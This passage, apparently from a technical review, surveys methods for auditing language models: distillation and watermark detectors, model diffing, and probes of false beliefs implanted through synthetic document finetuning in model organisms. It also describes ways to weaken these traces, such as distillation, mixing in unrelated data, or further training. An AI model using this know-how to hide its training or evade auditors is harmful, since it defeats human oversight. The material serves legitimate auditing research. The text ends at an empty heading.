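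The size of the gap depends much more on the teacher than on the student. Two of the teachers wrote out long reasoning and left a strong signal. The third, a Llama model, didn't, and its signal was weak. A stricter version of the test, which required a statistically significant gap on both sets of prompts, detected that signal in only one of the Llama model's seven students. A threshold suited to one teacher can therefore be badly wrong for another. When a student's teacher was left out of both the data used to set the threshold and the list of candidates, the stricter test picked a wrong teacher for 5 of the 19 students. It made no such errors when the threshold came from students of the same teachers. With only three teachers, these results are suggestive at best.

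### Two other signals

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, used a paired format much like the distinguishing test's. They trained nine pairs of students, each on a different dataset for coding, mathematics, science or riddles. In each pair, one student learned from DeepSeek-R1 and the other did not, and a detector had to identify which one had.

The detector compares expert routing. Some language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks. Li and colleagues record which experts a model uses for each kind of task and which it tends to use together, on the theory that a student model picks up these routing patterns from its teacher. If they can't see inside a model, they train a separate mixture-of-experts model to imitate its answers to 280 prompts and examine that model's routing instead. They suspect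 the model whose routing is closer to the teacher's of having been trained on the teacher's outputs.

Using only text from the teacher and both students, the detector was right about all nine pairs. Guessing would get all nine right about once in 500 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from 66% to 100%. A simpler classifier that learned the style of each model's answers got seven pairs right, and the difference is too small to show that routing works better. Attempts to make the students reveal which model they came from never identified the distilled one.

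The teacher's owner can prepare for an audit by watermarking the teacher's text. A watermark uses a secret key to influence which word the model picks when several would do, leaving a statistical pattern that only someone with the key can find. A student trained on enough watermarked text picks up a trace of this pattern. Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026, according to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026).

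To find the trace, Chang and colleagues collect the suspect student's answers to mathematics problems. They then take a small, unrelated model and compute how its weights would have to change to make those answers more likely. They do the same for the teacher's answers, written once with the real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys, and remove the directions of change that are common to ordinary models. If the student learned from the teacher's watermarked text, the direction computed from its answers should be closest to the one computed from the real key's answers. For a student that had never seen the watermarked text, the real key would be the closest match in one of 1,000 tests on average.

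At that false-alarm rate, the method detected 79% of 1,200 distilled students when the watermark depended on only one preceding token. An older method, which counts the words that the key favors, detected 29%. Among the 900 real-trained models in the earlier example, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce about one false accusation instead of 106.

Detection requires a large share of watermarked text. When the watermark depended on three preceding tokens, the method did no better than chance if 10% or less of the training examples were watermarked. The auditor also has to ask about the right subject, because students whose answers showed the watermark in mathematics showed almost no sign of it in ordinary chat. A developer can weaken the trace by training the student further on text without the watermark. When students were trained further on general reasoning examples, the method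 found the watermark in only 3% of them, at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms.

### Recognizing one generator and recognizing synthetic data

Most of these methods for large language models look for one particular teacher. That is enough for a distinguishing test with a known generator, because only one of the two models learned from it. The laboratory that built the Roman concrete pair knows which model wrote its documents, so a red team that can recognize that model's influence has found a real sign of synthetic training. An outside auditor has a harder task, because a developer might have used any generator, including one the auditor has never seen. Failing to find a particular teacher doesn't show that a model learned from real data.

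The watermark experiment shows the difference most clearly. Chang and colleagues also trained 50 students on unwatermarked text from the same teacher, and the method flagged none of them. This is the correct result for an owner looking for models trained on its own watermarked output, but an auditor looking for models trained on synthetic data would have missed all 50.

The "no" cases in the study by Rawat and colleagues have the same problem. They were the same 19 distilled students with the true teacher removed from the list of candidates, so the correct answer was no even though all of them had learned from model-written text. A perfect detector of synthetic data would have answered yes and been marked wrong. Li and colleagues define the undistilled student in each pair as one that received nothing from DeepSeek-R1, but that student may have been trained on text from other models.

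Some signs are specific to one family of generators. Rawat and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use characters outside the basic keyboard set unusually often, and that student models trained on o1's output do the same. This would help an auditor who suspected o1, but not one who suspected a generator that uses such characters less often. If one model writes a document and another paraphrases it, nobody yet knows which of the two Rawat and colleagues' method would identify as the source, although the document is synthetic either way.

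The best evidence for a more general trace comes from Wu and colleagues, whose audit usually worked even when the auditor and the developer used different generators. Their classifiers also carried traces of individual generators. Tuned queries had 94.5% accuracy in identifying which of the four generators had supplied the film reviews, compared with 25% for guessing.

Synthetic reviews may leave the general trace because the generator had to write to a given verdict. If so, people paid to write clearly positive or clearly negative reviews might produce the same trace. Researchers could test this by adding classifiers trained on reviews that people wrote to the same instructions. If the audit flagged these classifiers too, it would be detecting writing to order rather than synthetic data.

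A red team that wants to show it can recognize synthetic data in general should test itself on generators it didn't use to build its method. The number of generators then limits what it can conclude, just as the number of pairs does in a test with one generator. Rawat and colleagues had three teachers in their controlled experiments, and Wu and colleagues had four generators. With one pair of models per generator, even a perfect score on four unfamiliar generators would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

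## Tests that use output probabilities and activations

A red team that has the starting model and both finetuned copies can look directly for what finetuning changed, an approach called model diffing. Comparing the models' activations requires white-box access, while comparing their output probabilities requires only grey-box access. Either comparison can show what a model's training documents were about, and comparing output probabilities can even recover names and numbers from them. But researchers developed these methods to find out what a model had learned, not who or what wrote the documents, so they help tell the models apart only if the recovered content differs between synthetic and real data.

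### The activation difference lens

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A finetuned model has the same layers as its starting model, so anyone with both sets of weights can run both models on the same text and subtract one model's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces the activation difference lens, which does this with text unrelated to the finetuning.

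1. Give both models 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. Record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample.
3. Subtract the starting model's activations from the finetuned model's.
4. Average the differences over all the samples, separately for each of the five positions.

If h is the activation at position j, the average difference is

δⱼ = average over samples of (hⱼ in the finetuned model − hⱼ in the starting model).

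The averaging cancels most of what is specific to each sample, leaving a constant shift that finetuning adds regardless of the input.

The researchers made these differences readable in two ways. The first, a tool called Patchscope, gives a model a prompt that repeats each token after an arrow, and inserts the average difference at the end, where the next token would be. The model continues the pattern with a token that fits the inserted numbers. For a model trained to like cats, the ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

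The second way is steering, which adds a multiple of the difference to the finetuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. The multiple is the largest that keeps the output coherent. When the researchers steered a model finetuned to hold false beliefs about cakes and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write instructions for baking a cake.

They applied the lens to 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the organisms had false beliefs from SDF, including some about Roman concrete. Six had learned from bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and six played a guessing game with a secret word. The last was the cat-loving model, which got its preference from training only on number sequences. Depending on the model and the type of organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were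 relevant to the finetuning.

To check that such clues are useful to someone who doesn't know the answer, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could send a limited number of prompts to both the starting model and the finetuned one before it had to describe the finetuning. Another language model, which was given the answer, graded the description from 1 to 5.

| Clues from the lens | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
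|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 91% of organisms | 30% |
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens helped far more than extra prompts did. But for an SDF organism, a grade of 2 requires identifying only the rough subject of the documents. Auditors can usually use the lens to find that a model was trained on documents about baking, and less often that it learned to recommend an oven temperature of 450°F.

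The starting model doesn't have to be an exact match. For ten of the SDF organisms, the researchers replaced it with an earlier version from before chat training, and the agent did about as well. This would help an auditor who can find only an older public checkpoint. The distillation detector of Rawat and colleagues is more sensitive to the choice of comparison model, and failed completely on some student models when the comparison model lacked instruction training.

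### Why the lens can read the subject

The researchers think finetuning creates a constant push toward the documents' shared subject because the push helps the model predict those documents. They tested this on three models by removing the push, replacing the part of the finetuned model's activation that lay along the average difference with the starting model's value. All three models became worse at predicting their finetuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the push is a form of overfitting. The third became slightly worse, but replacing activations along arbitrary directions harmed it about as much.

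This explanation also applies to documents written by people. Forty thousand human-written documents about Roman concrete would share a subject too, so a red team that applied the lens to both copies would probably find words about concrete in both. The study included no model trained on a matched human corpus, so it can't show whether synthetic or human-written documents leave a stronger trace.

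The paper's tests of broader training suggest that the trace is stronger when the training examples are more alike. The researchers found little or no readable trace when they compared three models with their chat-trained versions. They also examined models that other researchers had finetuned to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images. The training examples for these models were less alike than those in the narrow corpora, and the trace was faint, though it still helped the agent in some cases. If synthetic documents about concrete are more alike than human ones, the synthetic-trained model might have the stronger trace. But a human corpus drawn from a single engineering journal could also leave a strong trace, so the red team would have to use reference models to measure how much the strength varies among real corpora.

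With a matched pair, there is a more direct comparison. If the red team subtracts one copy's average difference from the other's, the starting model cancels out:

(h of A − h of the starting model) − (h of B − h of the starting model) = h of A − h of B.

The team can therefore compare A with B directly, even without the starting model. Any push toward concrete that both copies share also cancels, leaving the effects of differences between the two corpora. Those differences could include the generator's habits but also any accidental mismatch in topics, so the result is less informative if the corpora are poorly matched.

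### Contrastive decoding diffing

The lens usually reveals a subject, but Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) recovered specific facts with less access in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*. Their method, contrastive decoding diffing, requires the probabilities that both models assign to the next token, but not their weights or activations.

The method first drops the chat format, which encourages a model to answer questions helpfully. Instead, the model continues raw text, as it did in its original training. This text is either a single word ("The", "In", "A" or "It") or empty. With so little text to continue, the model before finetuning doesn't strongly favor any subject, so finetuning has more influence on what comes next. The tester also doesn't need to guess the finetuning subject in advance.

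The method then exaggerates the difference between the models each time it chooses a token. Up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the formula is

log p = (1 + β) log p_finetuned − β log p_base,

where p_base comes from the starting model and β sets the strength of the exaggeration. With β = 0, this is ordinary sampling from the finetuned model. With β = 1, the default, each token's probability becomes proportional to p_finetuned² / p_base.

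Suppose a text has reached the words "led by Dr." and only three first names are possible.

| Next token | Starting model | Finetuned model | p_finetuned² / p_base | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 5% | 30% | 1.80 | 77% |
| James | 75% | 50% | 0.33 | 14% |
| Sarah | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 9% |

The finetuned model still prefers James, but Elena is the name that finetuning made more likely, and the formula turns her 30% into 77%.

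Very rare tokens can distort this calculation. If a nonsense token had a probability of 0.001 in the finetuned model and 0.0000001 in the starting model, its ratio would be 10,000, and it would rank above all three names. The method therefore considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the finetuned model's most likely token. In the example, the cutoff is 5%, which excludes the nonsense token.

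Rawat and colleagues' distillation score compares the same two sets of probabilities on text that a candidate teacher has already written. Contrastive decoding uses them to write new text, so the tester doesn't need a list of candidate teachers.

#### What it recovered

Brzozowski and colleagues tested the method on the same 20 SDF organisms, which combine five sets of false facts with four models. They generated ten texts from each of the five openings and had a language model summarize the 50 texts in one description. Another run of that model graded the description three times. Their scale is stricter than the one used with GPT-5. A description that names only the subject scores at most 2, a 4 requires at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the implanted facts, and a 5 requires at least five.

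Contrastive decoding's average score was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 organisms. The activation difference lens, graded in the same way, averaged 2.42 and scored lower than contrastive decoding on 19 of the 20. Both methods failed on the remaining one, the largest model with the cake facts. For Roman concrete, contrastive decoding scored between 3.3 and 5, depending on the model. It took an average of 17 seconds on the three smaller models, compared with about 48 minutes for the lens.

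The result of 16 out of 20 depends partly on which language model reads the texts and writes the descriptions. With a different one, all 20 organisms reached a score of 4. The result also depends on the settings, which the researchers deliberately kept the same for every model. Three of the four lower scores came from the 32-billion-parameter model. Removing the cutoff for rare tokens and raising β to 2 increased that model's average score across the five sets of facts from 3.49 to 4.36.

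Much of the information is available without exaggeration. With β = 0, the smallest Gemma model averaged 3.71, compared with 4.31 at the default setting. A red team without access to probabilities could therefore learn something by giving a model a nearly empty opening and reading what it writes, if the interface accepts raw text. Exaggeration made a larger difference for the 32-billion-parameter model, which averaged only 1.82 without it.

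### How Dr. Elena Rodriguez got into the models

The recovered texts on all five subjects repeatedly quoted Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an expert who doesn't exist and whom nobody had meant to implant. The texts described her as a researcher of Mediterranean cake baking, the chair of a neurology committee at the US drug regulator, a chief technology officer with rules for reviewing code, a researcher of political communication in Kansas, and a researcher of the chemistry of ancient building materials.

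Brzozowski and colleagues traced the recurring expert's name to the model that wrote the training documents, a version of Claude Sonnet, which tended to use the same name for experts regardless of the subject. This is a form of mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing a few outputs when many others would work. The name "Sarah Chen" is a similar case.

The corpora thus contained Dr. Rodriguez as well as the false facts, which appeared in news stories, reports and guidelines that often quoted her. The organisms learned to predict whole documents, so they learned her name along with the oven temperature. Contrastive decoding then recovered her name because finetuning had made it more likely.

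The researchers checked the first and last steps by counting. They searched the training documents for her name and compared the result with 200 recovered texts on each subject, 50 from each of the four models.

| Subject | Training documents that name her | Recovered texts that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a drug | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| A comment in computer code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
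| A vote in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

She is common in both columns for the first four subjects. Her share of the recovered texts is lowest for Roman concrete, where she competed with Castelletti, a character from the implanted story.

The cake corpus doesn't fit, because her name is in only about 200 of its 40,000 documents but in almost half of the recovered texts. A name's rate in recovered text is therefore a poor guide to its rate in the corpus. Some of these mentions may also have another source, such as a tendency to produce the name that the starting models already had. The formula doesn't remove such a tendency. If both models give a name the same probability p, then (1 + β) log p − β log p = log p, and the name remains about as likely as before. A red team that finds a suspicious name should therefore give the starting model the same openings and count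 how often the name comes up.

Other details also recurred across subjects. A Dr. Michael Chen appeared in texts about two of them. The figure 47% appeared in texts about drug approval, code comments and Roman concrete, although the three subjects are unrelated. The words "unprecedented" and "groundbreaking" were common in texts about all five subjects.

Six of the 20 descriptions by the language model that summarized the texts included an unprompted remark that the training data seemed synthetic or fabricated. One reason given was that the same author appeared in incompatible fields. These remarks are the closest the experiment comes to a distinguishing test, because they are judgments about the data's origin based only on text from the models. But all 20 organisms were synthetic-trained, so it is unknown how often such remarks would appear for real-trained models. The documents were also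 full of false claims, which can make text look fabricated whoever wrote it.

#### How long the name will work as a tell

The names a generator produces most often vary by model family and version. Brzozowski and colleagues report that one version of Claude Opus 4, when asked directly, still produced Elena Rodriguez in 17% of cases, but produced a newer common name, Elena Vasquez, in 30%. An auditor who knows these patterns could use a recovered name to estimate which model wrote a corpus and roughly when. As with any test for one generator, finding no familiar name does little to rule out synthetic data.

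The names are also spreading into text collected from the web. Within 60 days, an automated process registered 1,655 records on Zenodo, a public research archive, listing such invented experts as authors. A laboratory that gathers "human" documents about concrete from such archives might also collect Dr. Rodriguez. The real-trained model would then learn her name, which would mislead the red team. The laboratory can search for known invented names before training, or use documents from before such generators existed.

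### A narrow trace and a synthetic trace

Unlike the recovered oven temperature, the name "Dr. Rodriguez" is evidence about who wrote the documents. The other experiments in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* make this distinction clearer because they apply contrastive decoding to models trained on existing reasoning datasets.

The researchers finetuned a small Llama model on four collections of questions about causes and about time, one collection at a time and then all together. They made two versions of each model, one with written reasoning in the training answers and one without, for a total of ten models. A description of a model's training earned a high score only if it identified the kind of reasoning, the type of task and the format of the questions and answers.

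When the training answers contained no written reasoning, contrastive decoding scored 5 for each single dataset and 4 for the mixture. When they did contain reasoning, its scores ranged from 3 to 5, mostly because it often failed to detect the reasoning steps. The activation difference lens scored 1 or 2 in nearly every case. In some cases the recovered text reproduced the exact template of the training questions.

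COPA, one of the four datasets, is a set of everyday questions about cause and effect that dates from 2011, long before language models could have written it. Contrastive decoding identified it as easily as any of the others. Recovering a training template, a subject or even a quotation therefore shows that the finetuning was narrow, but not that the data was synthetic. The other datasets are weaker evidence for this. CLADDER, for example, contains made-up entities, some of which the method recovered word for word.

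For the Roman concrete pair, the method would probably produce text about harbor walls from both copies, and the red team would have to compare the two sets for signs of a generator. A recurring name is not enough evidence of one, because human authors writing about Roman concrete also keep quoting the same few specialists. The team can look up whether the specialist exists, which is easier to establish for a committee chair than for an engineer on an old forum.

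Names, figures and phrases that recur across unrelated subjects are stronger evidence, since a real person is unlikely to be an authority on both cakes and concrete. A single pair of models covers only one subject, so it can't reveal this recurrence. If the referee uses a different subject for each pair, as a large test may have to, the red team can search the text recovered from all the practice pairs and list the details that recur among the models it knows to be synthetic-trained but not among the real-trained ones. This would need no prior knowledge of the generator, but the list would work only for that generator and others that tend to repeat similar details.

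### The same quirk, trained in seven ways

The results of Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the red team cannot simply pick the copy whose training is easier to read as the one trained on synthetic data. Their model organisms showed a given quirk about equally often, whichever of the seven training methods was used to instill it. In the models based on OLMo, the false cake facts appeared in roughly 30% of relevant answers, the preference for Italian food in about 12%, and submarines in just under 80%.

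One of the seven methods mixes the quirk into the model's original training. The other six add it afterwards through preference training (DPO), training on example conversations, or SDF, each with and without unrelated data. To measure how readable the quirks were, the researchers used steering, two tools that translate activations into words, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations.

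The oracle received the difference in activations between an organism and its starting model on prompts unrelated to the quirk. A second language model used the oracle's descriptions to guess the quirk, and a judge given the correct answer marked the guess. Judges can mark too leniently, so the researchers also measured a noise floor by having the judge for one quirk mark results from models with a different quirk. The judge for the submarine quirk wrongly detected it in up to 6.4% of the results from Italian-food models, mainly because of a single prompt about intelligent machines in a dystopian future. A red team could do the same check for a distinguishing test by running its method on two models trained on real data and measuring how often it wrongly detects a generator's influence.

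The order of the methods varied by quirk, but quirks mixed into the original training were almost always the hardest or second-hardest to find with oracles and with steering. Comparing an organism with its starting model worked much better than examining the organism alone. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features with individual meanings, gave a result above the noise floor for only one of twelve models.

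#### Students that are harder to read than their teachers

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 student models on conversations written by the organisms or by models instructed to show the quirk. Each student started from a different model family than its teacher and showed the quirk about as often. The researchers could identify the quirk in 41.1% of attempts with the trained organisms, but in only 16.3% with their students. The rate was lowest, at 5.6%, for students whose teachers had learned by preference training.

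The researchers suggest that organisms are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student is trained only on its teacher's answers, which express the quirk in the teacher's ordinary way of writing, so it doesn't pick up the unnatural style.

The students learned their quirk entirely from model-written answers, and most of the organisms' own quirk data was also at least partly model-written, so two kinds of synthetic data produced very different readability. A red team that treats the more readable model as synthetic-trained would have called the teachers synthetic and the students real, although neither group had learned its quirk from purely human text. A laboratory could also use distillation to make its synthetic-trained model harder to recognize. The experiment doesn't show whether distillation also removes a persona such as Dr. Rodriguez, and a student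 might well learn to mention her from a teacher that often does.

#### What the "original" submarine data was

The researchers call one of the two kinds of submarine data described earlier original and non-synthetic, so comparing the two at first looks like a test of synthetic against real data. In the main text, they report that models trained on the other kind were harder to read with every tool and training method. In the figure's caption, they say only that this was generally true for steering and the logit lens.

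But even in the original data, the language model Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten the answers to mention submarines. The experiment therefore compares a model rewriting existing examples with a model inventing new ones, and people did not write the sentences that teach the quirk in any condition.

Even so, the direction of the result is a useful warning, because models trained on the more thoroughly synthetic data were less readable. One possible reason is that rewriting inserts submarines into answers about other topics, which creates a sharper contrast than planning an answer around submarines from the start. Neither this explanation nor the effect of the unequal amounts of training has been tested separately. A test to distinguish between them could use the same quirk with a third set of answers, rewritten by people.

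### Does unrelated data hide the trace?

The two research groups disagree most clearly about mixing in unrelated data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the researchers kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 web pages. One page for every ten documents weakened the trace, and with equal numbers of pages and documents, the agent's average grade was no higher than 2 in any setting. With two pages per document, steered text was hardly more similar to the training documents than ordinary output was. The researchers concluded that mixing mostly removes the trace, and recommended adding as much unrelated data as possible while preserving the model organism's intended behavior.

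Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding an equal amount of unrelated data. In their eight comparisons described earlier, which used the activation oracle, the effect went in both directions. The logit lens results leaned moderately toward mixed models being harder to read, but many of the readings were below the noise floor. For the students, mixing lowered the oracle's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on average when the teacher had learned from example conversations, but raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned by SDF.

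Part of the disagreement may come from what each group held constant. The first group fixed the number of synthetic documents and let the strength of the belief vary. In the Llama model, the belief weakened along with the trace, so some of the improvement there may only mean that the model had learned less. The belief weakened much less in the other two models, so this can't be the whole explanation. The second group fixed the strength of the quirk and let the amount of training vary. For the cake quirk with preference training, the mixed model saw about 6,750 quirk examples and the unmixed model saw 2,688. The additional examples could have restored the trace that dilution removed.

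The size of the original trace may matter too. The first group trained each of its organisms on 40,000 documents, while the second group trained its unmixed OLMo-based SDF organisms on fewer than 1,000. The first group found that training on fewer documents also weakens the trace, so the second group may have had less of it to remove. The groups also used different models and mostly different tools, and over a third of the chat data that the second group mixed in were duplicates.

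Both results fit the view that unrelated data weakens a strong push toward one subject but doesn't reliably hide a quirk. Even in the first study, mixing was less effective for the organisms trained on bad advice. After the researchers added general chat data, the agent with the lens still did better than an agent with 50 prompts and no lens. A laboratory that mixes in unrelated data to make its two models harder to tell apart should therefore measure the effect on them.

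A weaker trace of the subject may matter little for a distinguishing test, since both copies were trained on texts about concrete. The laboratory would want to hide the generator's influence, and neither study measured whether mixing does that. Adding one web page per document would halve the share of training texts that mention Dr. Rodriguez, from 43% to about 22% for Roman concrete. That may not be enough, given how often she surfaced from the cake corpus, where hardly any documents mention her.

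## Comparing implanted beliefs with ordinary knowledge

Testers can also look for the effects of synthetic data inside a single model. Suppose a laboratory uses SDF to teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F. The model also knows things from its general training, such as the boiling point of water. If testers can distinguish the cake claim from this other knowledge, the synthetic documents may be the reason. But this comparison controls for fewer differences than one between matched models. The cake claim is also false, the model learned it last, and thousands of documents repeated it, so testers could be detecting any of these differences instead.

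In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues measure "belief depth", or how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from general training. They test whether the model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly, whether the model keeps to the claim under scrutiny and challenge, and whether its activations represent the claim as they represent true statements.

The study compares synthetic document finetuning (SDF) with two other methods. Prompting puts the claim in the system prompt. For each claim, a version of Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one. Mechanistic editing makes a targeted change to the weights that seem to store a fact, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F. Most experiments implanted one of 24 false claims at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The claims fall into four groups, two of which depend on the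 model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

| Group | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes bake at 450°F |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Events after the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

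### Using the claim in other tasks

To test the cake claim, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to build a web page with a recipe. They also asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries, which depend on how hot the ovens are, and asked it to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which requires working out how quickly ovens wear out at their usual temperature. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true fact.

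Prompting and SDF both did well on these tests, though less well on egregious claims. Mechanistic editing mostly failed. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest, and adding more edits for each claim did not reliably help.

The results for events after the cutoff are harder to interpret. The real events were surprising, so even the unedited model often rated the false versions as more likely. A high score in this group may therefore have little to do with the implanting.

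These tests also can't distinguish a prompted model from an SDF model, so a model that is only acting as if a claim is true can pass. One of the subtle claims is that financial traders unconsciously favor prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology and neuroscience, both models said it should and cited the same invented studies.

### Scrutiny and challenge

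The researchers next told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. On the Kansas vote, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted and mechanistically edited models correctly answered that voters had rejected it.

Two further tests gave similar results. In one, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the false claim. In the other, a second language model argued against the claim over four turns. In most groups, SDF beliefs survived both tests, while prompted models often gave up the claim.

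Longer reasoning made little difference to SDF beliefs. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it mostly repeated itself. It changed its answer during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still gave 450°F. The small effect of longer reasoning may show only that developers have not trained models to question what they have learned.

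Implanted beliefs in egregiously false claims were more fragile. A model taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. A red team that set only physics problems would miss this inconsistency.

Some of the apparent fragility of implanted beliefs also appears in ordinary knowledge. SDF models often abandoned the implanted claim when a simulated web search returned the true account. But for most kinds of claim, the unedited model abandoned the true account about as often when the search returned the false one. Giving way to search results is therefore a poor sign that a belief was implanted, and testers need to put the same pressure on facts the model learned normally.

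#### Ruling out pretense

A model might also answer consistently because it has learned to act as if it holds a belief. In an independent replication of earlier SDF work, a researcher told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly, and the model scored 100% on four common measures of belief, including open questions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that SDF doesn't remove this problem, because checking an implanted belief requires essentially the same methods as checking any other belief.

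Slocum and colleagues tried to rule out pretense by asking questions where an answer based on the false claim would cause real harm. A model that was only pretending should drop the claim to avoid the harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, the model told to pretend dropped the claim much more often than the SDF model. This is good evidence that SDF does more than teach a role, though models sometimes give harmful answers while role-playing.

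### How a truth probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. If h is the list of activations at one layer, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

A total of 2 gives 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. The probe is called linear because it uses only this weighted sum. It can therefore find only properties that correspond to a single direction in the activations. It requires white-box access.

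Slocum and colleagues trained and applied a truth probe in four steps.

1. They made 200 true and false statements from DBpedia14, a collection of short descriptions sorted into categories. Each statement was a question with two possible categories, followed by one of them as the answer. For a description of a Colombian airline, "company" makes a true statement and "plant" a false one.
2. They ran the model on each statement and recorded the activations at layer 35 for the final token.
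3. They chose the weights that best separated the true statements from the false ones.
4. They applied the finished probe to 40 two-choice questions about each implanted claim, once with each answer.

For cakes, an ordinary model should give a reading of "true" when the answer is 350°F and "false" when it is 450°F. The belief rate is the share of cases in which these readings are reversed.

Prompting and SDF reversed the probe's readings for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones. Yet prompted models had given up many of the same claims under pressure. A "true" reading on this probe is therefore not enough to show that a model holds a claim the way it holds ordinary knowledge.

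#### A probe trained to catch implanted claims

The researchers then built a stricter test called adversarial probing. They used SDF to implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 40,000 documents per claim. They added 20 topics on which the model had received no extra training. They trained each probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Unlike the standard probe, it was trained on examples of implanted falsehoods and could learn what they had in common.

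These probes caught most of the false claims. They missed only SDF claims about events: three of the five about events before the cutoff, and all of those about events after it. The claims about events before the cutoff are the stronger evidence, because the model's original training contradicted them. The model had no knowledge of later events for the false claims to conflict with.

A model can apply the cake claim to ovens and budgets, and can defend it through a long chain of reasoning. But the claim belongs to the group that does worst when a model has to criticize its own claims, and the adversarial probes detected every claim in that group.

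### Falsehood or synthetic origin?

A probe that separates the cake claim from ordinary knowledge might be detecting that the claim is false or that the model learned it from synthetic documents. If every implanted claim in the probe's training set were false, the probe could succeed just by recognizing the effects of SDF. The 20 true implanted claims help distinguish the two explanations because a probe that relied on that shortcut would misclassify them.

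When Slocum and colleagues left out the true claims, the probes became better at catching false events from before the cutoff, although two of the five events still largely escaped detection. The researchers conclude that SDF leaves detectable traces. But the implanted claims were also among the last things the model learned, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment on training order showed that activations can carry traces of when something was learned. The improvement could therefore come from how recently the model learned the claims instead of from the synthetic text.

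The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to examine what one adversarial probe had learned. Some of the features the probe relied on respond to false statements and conspiracy theories, and one responds to hypothetical physics, such as a snail crawling around the moon. Others respond to things described as normal or traditional and push the probe toward "true", probably because the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did. A black-box tester can exploit the same pattern, because SDF models often brought up the implanted claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs.

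This clue comes from how the generator presented the claims. People might use the same words when reporting a surprising discovery, and a laboratory could instruct its generator to avoid them. The wording is therefore a sign of these documents, but may not indicate falsehood or synthetic text in general.

#### Looking for signs of disbelief

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, look for falsehood more directly. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates activations from a model's middle layers into words, like the logit lens but with a fitted correction. They count how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appear in the lens's output while the model answers.

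When the original Qwen3-8B received a false claim in its prompt, these words appeared much more often than when it received no claim. In a model finetuned on synthetic documents about the claim, they appeared about as rarely as when a model recalled true facts. The finetuned model still reacted to other false claims, so it had not lost its general ability to recognize falsehoods.

But a low count doesn't show where the model got the claim, because the lens measures only whether the model treats a claim as false. Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model on documents about roughly a thousand claims. They put each document's claim in a tag before it, so that the model would accept whatever the tag contained. When they put a new false claim in the tag, the count was again low, although the model had never been trained on a document about that claim.

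#### When the standard of comparison moves

Training can also change the ordinary knowledge used for comparison. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that models trained on synthetic documents became more likely to treat unrelated fictional things as real. The original Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from science fiction, a 3% chance of being real, and after SDF the average was 53%. The gap between real and made-up things on a truth probe shrank from 30.0 to 9.7 percentage points.

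If a model has become more credulous in general, the fact that it accepts an implanted claim is weaker evidence that it holds that specific belief. Testers should therefore also ask about invented things that the documents never mention. The problem is probably smaller in *Believe It or Not*, because its standard recipe puts a fixed tag before each document, and a similar tag removed most of the drift in Nutter and colleagues' experiments.

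The stage of training also matters. Nutter and colleagues trained the model on the same documents before it became an assistant, then added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. The gap on the truth probe was 18.6 points, about twice the gap with ordinary SDF. The documents were equally synthetic in both cases, so part of the gap must come from when the model was trained on them.

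### The missing control

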